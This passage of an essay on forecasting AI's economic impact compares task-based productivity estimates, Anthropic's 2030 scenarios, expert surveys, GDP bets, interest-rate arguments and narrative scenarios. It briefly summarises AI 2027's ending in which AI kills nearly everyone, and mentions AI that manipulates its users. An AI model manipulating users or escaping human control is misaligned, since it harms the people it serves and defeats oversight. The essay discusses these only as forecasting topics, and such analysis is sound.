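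AI's contribution to growth depends on how fast adoption rises, not on how high it is, so the contribution peaks if adoption follows an S-curve and the set of tasks is nearly fixed. Suppose a technology would raise productivity by 3% if everyone used it. It adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in a year when adoption goes from 45% to 55%, but only 0.03 points in a year when adoption goes from 95% to 96%, although almost everyone is benefiting from it by then.

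Penn Wharton's long-run inputs also imply a ceiling. Multiplying 15% of the economy by a 40% labour saving and a labour share of about 60% gives 3.6%, very close to the projection for 2075. The projection therefore describes a level effect. Any projection that starts with a fixed list of tasks and lets adoption approach a limit will plateau, so this one isn't evidence that AI's real effect will level off. If AI kept becoming able to do new kinds of work, one S-curve of adoption would follow another and the plateau could come much later.

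### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, let the list of affected tasks grow. They work for or with Anthropic, which published the model in September 2026. The core of it is still Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain on each

Only cognitive work counts as exposed, meaning the work of the 62% of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. In mid-2026 AI affects 14% of tasks, and people use it for a tenth of the work on those tasks, so they do about 1.4% of all work with AI. The three scenarios start from these figures and diverge.

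| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
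| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a natural logarithm, ln(1.57). The full model gives 3.1%.

The same product is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as large a share of the work on them, and the gain is 2.7 times as large on the log scale. The three inputs contribute about equally to the difference, whereas exposure dominated in the comparison of Acemoglu with Aghion and Bunel. The extreme scenario requires both very capable AI and unusually fast diffusion. Use would have to rise from 10% to 60% of the affected work in three and a half years, and earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly.

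More than half of the extra GDP comes from investment. In the modest scenario, the capital stock is 2.3% larger than without AI. Since capital earns 40% of income, this adds about 0.9% to GDP, on top of the 0.7% from TFP. The extreme scenario needs 56% more capital by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds fairly easily, because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can complete in a year or two. If the supply responds much less, GDP in the extreme scenario is only 21% higher, and if it responds without limit, GDP is 43% higher.

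The scenarios also differ in whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The difference barely affects TFP, because a task becomes cheaper either way, but it affects who gains. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its work without a person, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, even though the economy is a third larger.

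Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the AI systems whose effects the model describes, and expectations of a large effect help it attract customers and investors. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also says that the model will inform the company's policy proposals. The economists published their equations and received comments from outside reviewers, including Acemoglu, whom Anthropic didn't ask to endorse the conclusions. They also started with productivity gains only about a quarter as large, on the log scale, as an earlier Anthropic estimate based on conversations with its Claude models.

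A stake in the outcome could have more influence on the choice of scenarios. The figures for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them, but a reader who sees the three scenarios in columns side by side may treat them as equally likely. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

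The 15.4% growth rate is also a poor guide to growth after 2030. The share of tasks AI affects and its use on those tasks both follow S-curves, which level off when AI affects all cognitive tasks and is fully used on them. If AI reached both ceilings and its productivity gain kept rising as fast as in the extreme scenario, the simple formula would add 0.6 × 0.624 × 0.10, or 3.7 points a year, to TFP growth, compared with about 6 points in 2030. Bottlenecks would reduce this further. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, which could extend AI to physical work and raise growth again.

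### How far the multiplication holds

Hulten's theorem is a local approximation, so it is accurate for small changes and less so for large ones. The error is modest in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where the simple formula gives 14.4% and the full model 13.4%, but it becomes serious when AI transforms a large part of the economy. In the earlier example where half of all tasks become ten times as productive, the log form of the theorem gives 3.2 times the original output, whatever the elasticity between tasks. If the elasticity is one half, output actually rises to only 1.8 times its original level.

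The theorem overstates the gain from large changes in that case because it keeps spending shares fixed, and so misses the shift in spending that Baumol described. Most of what economists leave out of the sum, however, makes the forecast too low.

The sum covers only tasks that already exist. A similar calculation for electric motors in 1890 could have counted the savings on pumping and lighting but not the value of refrigerators. According to Cunningham, Penn Wharton urges considerable caution about its own projections because they leave out new products and quality improvements. Acemoglu discusses new tasks but warns that some may harm people. For example, AI that manipulates its users could add to measured output while making them worse off.

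Assuming a single cost saving also leaves out what happens after a firm adopts AI. Jones and Tonetti point out that if automation proceeds smoothly, a firm switches a task to machines when machines and workers cost the same. The switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than the workers would have. An economist who measured savings soon after adoption could therefore find almost none, even for a technology that eventually proved very valuable. Penn Wharton, like Korinek and colleagues, partly allows for this by letting the saving grow, but both have to assume how fast.

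Of the things task-by-task estimates leave out, faster research matters most for whether growth stays high. In 2023 Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated that AI could make cognitive workers 30% more productive. Because cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, this would raise output by 18%, which they spread over ten years. This gain raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. They then added one percentage point of growth every year, reasoning that more productive researchers would invent things faster. With both effects, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI. The 18% comes from a task calculation, but they assumed the extra point of growth, which makes the acceleration last.

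Korinek and colleagues calculate the effect of additional research and find it very small. In their extreme scenario, the economy spends about 32% more on research by 2030. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but this would take decades, and the stock would be only 0.6% larger by 2030. The calculation leaves out the possibility that research makes AI better at automating work, which is the feedback behind most models of explosive growth. They say their estimate is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer made the same criticism.

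Defenders of the method can reply that savings on existing tasks are the only one of these effects anyone has measured. Researchers have timed thousands of people working with and without AI, but no one has comparable data on products that don't exist yet or discoveries that AI might speed up. Adding guesses about these would make a forecast more complete but not more reliable. Acemoglu also states that the estimate applies when AI's effects come from making tasks cheaper.

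This is a good defence of counting the measured savings first, but it doesn't justify the claim in Acemoglu's abstract that TFP will rise by "no more than" 0.71% in ten years, because leaving out an unmeasured effect amounts to assuming it is zero. The IMF economists were more careful about the time horizon. Cunningham reports that they limited their forecast to five years because the method doesn't capture longer-term transformation.

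Measurements of AI's capabilities, diffusion and productivity gains should narrow the range of forecasts well before GDP figures do. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says that we will see in the next year or two how quickly these are increasing. Almost all of the difference in GDP between the three scenarios appears after 2027, and a recession or a financial crisis could easily hide it at first.

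## Surveys, forecasting panels, bets and market prices

Task-by-task estimates depend on a few inputs that an economist has to choose. Researchers can instead ask many informed people what they expect, or infer expectations from how people bet and invest. These forecasts can draw on everything a person knows, including growth theory and test results, but it is hard to check how each person combined that information.

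### What economists and AI experts expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey on AI and the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

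Respondents first gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI's capabilities at the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The table shows the average probabilities.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
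| Moderate | Do almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave them 61%. On average, then, the two groups had similar expectations about AI capability in 2030.

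Respondents then forecast average annual GDP growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table shows the median forecasts. The last column shows the typical respondent's 80% interval, the range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid | 80% interval, 2045–2049, rapid |
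| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists expected AI to improve a great deal but growth to stay close to the 2.4% a year that the American economy had averaged over the previous five years. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth no faster than in the 1990s. Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra percentage point of annual growth in that scenario would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast.

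The reason economists gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion, and they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists their other reasons. Some expected an ageing population, trade wars and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. Others thought power stations, data centres and robot factories would take too long to build, or noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

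Some economists also thought that AI would reduce growth if it drove many people out of the workforce. This is a weak argument when machines have taken over those people's work, unless mass unemployment leads to unrest. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles.

### Whether the economists' two beliefs fit together

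The economists' forecasts are arithmetically consistent. The economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance and forecast 3.5% growth in it, compared with 2.5% overall. Growth in the other two scenarios must then average about 2.3%, because (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5)/0.86 ≈ 2.3. The rapid scenario therefore raises the overall forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points.

A median can also hide a small chance of an extreme outcome. Someone who expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario and 2.3% otherwise would have an average forecast of 6.2%, but their median would still be close to 2.3%. The overall forecasts therefore provide little information about explosive growth. The forecasts for the rapid scenario provide much more, and they show that the typical economist doubted that even very capable AI would cause it.

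That doubt is harder to defend for the late 2040s than for the late 2020s. By 2045, AI that surpassed people at most tasks would have been available for about fifteen years, at no more than human cost, so slow diffusion explains less. A better explanation comes from the bottleneck models in growth theory, in which a few tasks that AI can't do could hold back the whole economy. The economists' other answers fit this explanation. In the rapid scenario, they expected 55% of adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% at the start of 2025.

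The forecasts also don't cover the years when growth might be fastest. Respondents forecast growth for 2025–2029, before the rapid scenario's systems would be fully developed, and for 2045–2049. An economist who expected AI to cause ten years of very fast growth in the 2030s, followed by a return to 3.5%, would give the same answers as one who expected no boom. Karger and colleagues' figure for the size of the economy in 2050 assumes that growth changes smoothly between the two periods.

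"Almost the same growth" also understates how much economists expect from AI, because American growth would probably slow without it as the population ages. Two long-term forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%, around a percentage point below the economists' 2.5%. The economists also expected TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.5%, similar to the increase that followed the computing boom of the late 1990s.

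### Where AI experts differ

In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years, while economists expected 3.5%, which would take about 20. Even 5.3% is far below the rates that some prominent people in the industry have suggested. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei's figure of 10–15% and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. Either these people expect faster growth than most of the industry does, or the AI experts who took the survey were unusually cautious.

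It isn't clear what accounts for the extra growth the AI experts forecast. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2040s was 2.5%, the same as the economists', and they expected slightly fewer people to work. They may have expected far more investment in machines that replace workers. Their median answers may also be inconsistent with each other, because medians on separate questions need not describe any one person's view.

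Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different views about how quickly AI would improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite. But the scenarios only specify what AI can do by 2030, so two people who both assume the rapid scenario might imagine very different AI in 2045. Part of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be about AI's capabilities.

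Discussion may not resolve the disagreement between technologists and economists. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they remain far apart even with an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may differ more than their beliefs about AI.

### Who answered, and why accuracy didn't pay

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, which changed the results only slightly. They couldn't correct for differences in opinion. For example, people who already thought AI was important may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the survey. Only two of the 69 economists were on the study's list of famous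 economists, which included Nobel laureates.

Experts earned $100 an hour, with $500 prizes for the best written explanations. This gave them a financial reason to think carefully, but not to be right. Paying for accuracy would hardly help with a forecast for 2050, since few people would work harder today for a prize they might collect in 24 years. Scored track records can help show whether experts' long-range forecasts have been accurate in the past.

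### How the wording changes the public's forecast

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight increasingly difficult cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. They also asked whether AI would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would take to find another job. The researchers put the median answers into their economic model instead of relying on a direct forecast of growth. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is about 8% higher than without AI.

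An 8% gain spread over the five years from 2025 to 2029 would add about 1.6 percentage points to growth each year. But when members of the public in Karger and colleagues' study forecast annual growth directly, their median for the same years was 2.4%, which implies almost no change.

Some of this gap may come from differences in the samples and dates, but the questions probably mattered too. Karger and colleagues showed respondents past growth figures, which gave them an obvious number to stay close to. People asked about AI's abilities have no such number, and few could work out what their answers imply for GDP. In Anthropic's survey, the model was used to calculate this, with added assumptions such as how much investment would respond. The 8% therefore combines public opinion with economic modelling, and it would be wrong to say that the typical American expects it.

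### The 15% growth bet

Unlike survey respondents, bettors can lose money on a careless forecast, and they have to agree with an opponent in advance on exactly what would prove them wrong.

In August 2026 Ben Moll offered to bet against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the three bets that resulted, all at odds of 4 to 1.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
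| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 18% in a year but would be no higher than its old peak.

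The bettors use official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Payments rise with consumer prices. Nobody has set money aside, so the bets rely on the bettors' reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

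In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) described a version of the bet with stakes of $80,000 against $20,000. It named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. Neither appears in the August terms, so the bet may have grown since.

At 4 to 1, someone betting on fast growth breaks even on average if its probability is 20%, because a 20% chance of winning $4 offsets an 80% chance of losing $1. The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill thinks the probability is above 20% and Moll thinks it is below. It doesn't show how far above or below, since someone who was 25% confident and someone who was 90% confident could both have taken MacAskill's side.

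Even the 20% is not quite right, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are rich. Suppose it would be worth half as much in a world of explosive growth. The fast-growth side's winnings would then be worth only $2 for each dollar at risk, so they would come out ahead only if the probability of explosive growth were above one-third. Moll's side could accept the bet at any probability below one-third, because they would have to pay only in a world where they could easily afford it.

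Economist Alex Tabarrok, who has called a bet "a tax on bullshit", writes in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that he thinks both sides are sincere and that he would side with Moll.

The bet's result will be only limited evidence about how much growth accelerates. Moll would win even if income per person grew by 10% a year from 2027 to 2033 and almost doubled, although he and Imas consider growth that fast extremely unlikely. Anthropic's extreme scenario has GDP growth of 15.4%, or about 15% per person, which is close to the threshold. MacAskill would need only one year of such growth to win, so his winning wouldn't show that the acceleration would last.

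### Bets with longer deadlines and other measures

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer-term wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output or energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. Including energy use gives Barnett another way to win if output statistics miss the change.

Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP is a good guide to which of two countries is better off today, but a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better. If all we knew about two futures was how much GDP would grow by 2046, we might often do better to hope for the one with slower growth. A bet or survey about GDP could therefore mislead us about how far society had changed, even if everyone agreed on the figures.

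The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky avoided official figures in their own bet, which runs to the end of 2044. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI's effects are dramatically good or dramatically bad. Growth in world output counts "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan decides whether the conditions have plausibly been met. This lets them count changes that statisticians would miss, but Karnofsky has to trust the judgement of Caplan, who would be paying him. Karnofsky also may not survive to collect if the outcome is catastrophic.

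### What interest rates should reveal

Bond markets involve far more money than any of these bets. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) would be high if investors expected either explosive growth or human extinction.

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, the yearly real rate r is given by

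1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)/(1 − p)

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and p is the chance that humanity dies out during the year. With impatience of 1%, expected growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth instead, the rate would be 31%. With growth back at 2% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be about 14%.

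When Chow and colleagues wrote, real rates were far below those levels, so they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI in the next few decades. If they're right, someone who expects it sooner could profit by borrowing at a fixed long-term rate.

But real interest rates can only rule out an expectation that is both widespread and confident. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2% for thirty years or jump to 30% after ten years. For a thirty-year loan, the same formula gives these real rates.

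| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Thirty-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 8.6% |

A 20% chance of transformation, the break-even probability in Moll's bet, adds less than a percentage point to interest rates. Lenders value repayment mainly in case growth stays slow, when the money would be most useful, and a small chance of enormous wealth hardly changes this. An equal chance of extinction within the thirty years has almost exactly the same effect on rates. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference of this size, so low rates are strong evidence that most investors are not sure of a transformation but weak evidence about whether they give it a 5% or a 20% chance.

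Interest rates might also not rise when people expect growth, because rates depend on how much savers expect to spend, and GDP can grow without most savers sharing in the gains. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI would save more, which would push rates down. Wealthy people might also keep saving if they expected AI to lead to something worth waiting for, such as a life-extending treatment. Rates could also rise for more ordinary reasons, such as companies borrowing heavily to build data centres.

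Investors who expect a transformation also have limited power to correct the market. Someone who thinks rates will soar in 2040 might have to hold a losing position for fourteen years, and would receive the profit when money mattered least.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that people worried about AI risk have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful before it becomes dangerous, so they want the same shares as people who expect it to go well. Investors who expect neither outcome may want them too, because AI companies could make enormous profits in an economy that grows by only 2.5% a year.

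## Written scenarios of a changed society

Surveys and bets usually concern a few numbers, such as the growth rate in 2033. Scenario writers describe a sequence of events, including who loses work, which governments come into conflict and how people respond. They cover social change in far more detail than other forecasters, but their forecasts are harder to test because a scenario can contain hundreds of claims, most without a probability.

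### From a device to a new social order

Suppose engineers invent an earpiece that translates every language perfectly. A writer might reason that it will become cheap, that most people will wear one, that they will use it to talk to foreigners, that these conversations will make them like foreigners more, and that governments will then be unable to win support for wars.

In many predictions about new technology, as in this one, the writer assumes that the device works and nearly everyone uses it, then works out what users could do with it. The writer leaves out how institutions would respond. A government that wanted a war could jam the earpieces, or use them to spread propaganda in forty languages.

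Even if each of the five steps seems likely, all five together may be unlikely, because small doubts about each step compound. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%. Doubts compound in the same way along the four links from AI to society.

| Chance of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
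| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |

Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the longer story can't be more likely than one of its parts.

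If a writer gives each of five steps an 80% chance without regard to the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Suppose society is equally likely to welcome new technology, which gives each step a 95% chance, or to resist it, which gives each step a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but because the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of all five is 44%.

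Steps in a scenario can also work against each other. The faster AI takes over people's jobs, the more likely voters are to demand restrictions on it, and a writer who assumes institutions won't react will miss this.

If multiplying the probabilities of each step in a scenario gives a low result, that result applies only to that scenario. The outcome may still be likely, because other routes can lead to it. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

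### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what could go right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He sets aside whether and when anyone will build it, though he thought it could come as early as 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

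Amodei lists factors that could limit what intelligence achieves: slow experiments, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time.

The argument is most detailed for biology. Amodei estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of biological progress, and that many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that the same people often make several such discoveries, and that biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

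The CRISPR delay is reasonable evidence that talent was scarce, but a missed opportunity is easier to spot afterwards than to pick out beforehand from thousands of curiosities that lead nowhere. If researchers have to test most of these curiosities to find the valuable one, laboratory capacity may limit progress more than a shortage of ideas does.

Amodei is less confident about economics. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic policy and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level. If the 20% is growth in total output and population grows by 2.5% a year, income per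 person would still be below $10,000 after ten years.

He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, and thinks it may help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore offers more a plan than a forecast, in which a coalition of democracies gains the lead in AI and shares its benefits with countries that support it.

Amodei's scenario also ends too early to show whether a plateau or a lasting acceleration follows. If AI uses up a century's worth of discoveries in ten years and progress then slows to its old pace, people will be much healthier, but this will be a level effect, a one-time gain with no lasting increase in the rate of progress.

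### How Amodei's claims have changed

In an interview with Patel (2026), Amodei said that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year and attributed this view to the 2024 essay, where 20% was a goal for poor countries. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, he only wondered whether AI could bring rich countries into the "10% growth range", and suggested 25% for India. Moll and Imas cite 10–15%. Over ten years, 10% annual growth multiplies output by 2.6, and 20% multiplies it by 6.2. None of these growth rates comes with a calculation like those in Anthropic's numerical scenarios.

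Amodei told Patel that there was roughly an even chance of powerful AI within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance within ten. He was less sure how soon large revenues would follow, and allowed for a delay of up to five years. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two in advance. If it bought enough to support tenfold annual revenue growth and revenue grew only fivefold, he said, the company would go bankrupt. Anthropic therefore buys less computing power than it would if it relied on his hopes alone.

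Patel objected that slow diffusion is often an excuse for AI that isn't good enough. He argued that companies go to great trouble to hire people, and that an AI that could read all of a company's files in minutes should be easier to take on. Amodei answered that even a good product has to pass legal and security checks, and that managers have to plan how to introduce it. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

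Amodei's view of the social effects has become more cautious. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, but by May 2026 he was "changing the narrative", according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

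### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that the effect of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, uses its AI to speed up AI research, and has systems far beyond human ability by the end of the year. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and brings its AI under control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

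Governments act in these scenarios, but they have very little time. Courts, elections and trade unions hardly matter because the decisive events take only a few months.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland accepts that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, but he thinks it is worthwhile because it forces writers to commit to specific claims, which also makes their work easier to grade.

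In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* how fast each measured quantity had moved compared with the story. They found that overall progress was at about 65% of the story's pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted rise |
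| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | A lead of zero to two months |

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A simple average of the predictions gives 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. They expected it slightly later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow.

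In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Part of the rise may have come from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. The exact figure makes only a modest difference to the forecast dates. Kokotajlo estimates that AI that can replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

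These grades mostly concern AI and the companies that make it. The February review covered no predictions about jobs or national politics, and some of the statements it marked correct were already true when the story came out. The August review covered a few social and political claims, and the story did poorly on them. The authors called their forecast of public attention to AI their "biggest predictive error", because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They suspect that the survey was a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the story places in mid-2026.

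An earlier scenario by Kokotajlo had a similar weakness. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right, although the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. The blog's author helped write AI 2027, so the judgment is not independent. Still, these results suggest that the group is better at forecasting what AI can do than how people will react to it.

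AI 2027's largest social claims, about mass unemployment, war and human extinction, have not yet been graded. Accurate predictions for 2025 are only weak evidence for them, because a forecaster can predict software revenue correctly and still misjudge whether a president would let an AI company race ahead.

Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them clearer but leaves out delays imposed by governments, which a forecast of the actual date would have to take into account.

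### AI as a normal technology

Also in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions keep control of the technology and largely set the pace of change, not that its effects will be small.

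They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, which can happen quickly. Companies then turn the methods into applications that are reliable enough for real work. Finally, people and organisations adopt the applications, which often means changing jobs, rules and habits. Faster invention does little to speed up adoption if a hospital still needs years to test a product and retrain its staff.

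One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that many American hospitals used. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly.

The argument that adoption will be slow is weaker where mistakes do little harm and are easy to find. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) note in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. AI might also do some of the work that slows adoption, such as writing safety documents or adapting old software. Neither point applies much where the delay comes from waiting to see what happens to patients.

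| | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Powerful AI, assumed from the start | AI automates its own research in 2027 | Steady progress, with reliability a persistent problem |
| Spread | Fast, but limited by experiments and laws | Fastest inside AI companies and governments | Decades |
| Institutions | Must act if people are to benefit | Have months to react | Set the pace |
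| Main period | Five to ten years after powerful AI | 2025 to 2030 | Several decades |

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of AI 2027's authors published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", meaning AI that could do nearly everything as well as the best people, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about AI's future capabilities.

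Slow adoption over the next year or two would therefore do little to show which group is right, because both expect slow adoption while AI falls short of strong AGI.

### Earlier promises of peace and democracy

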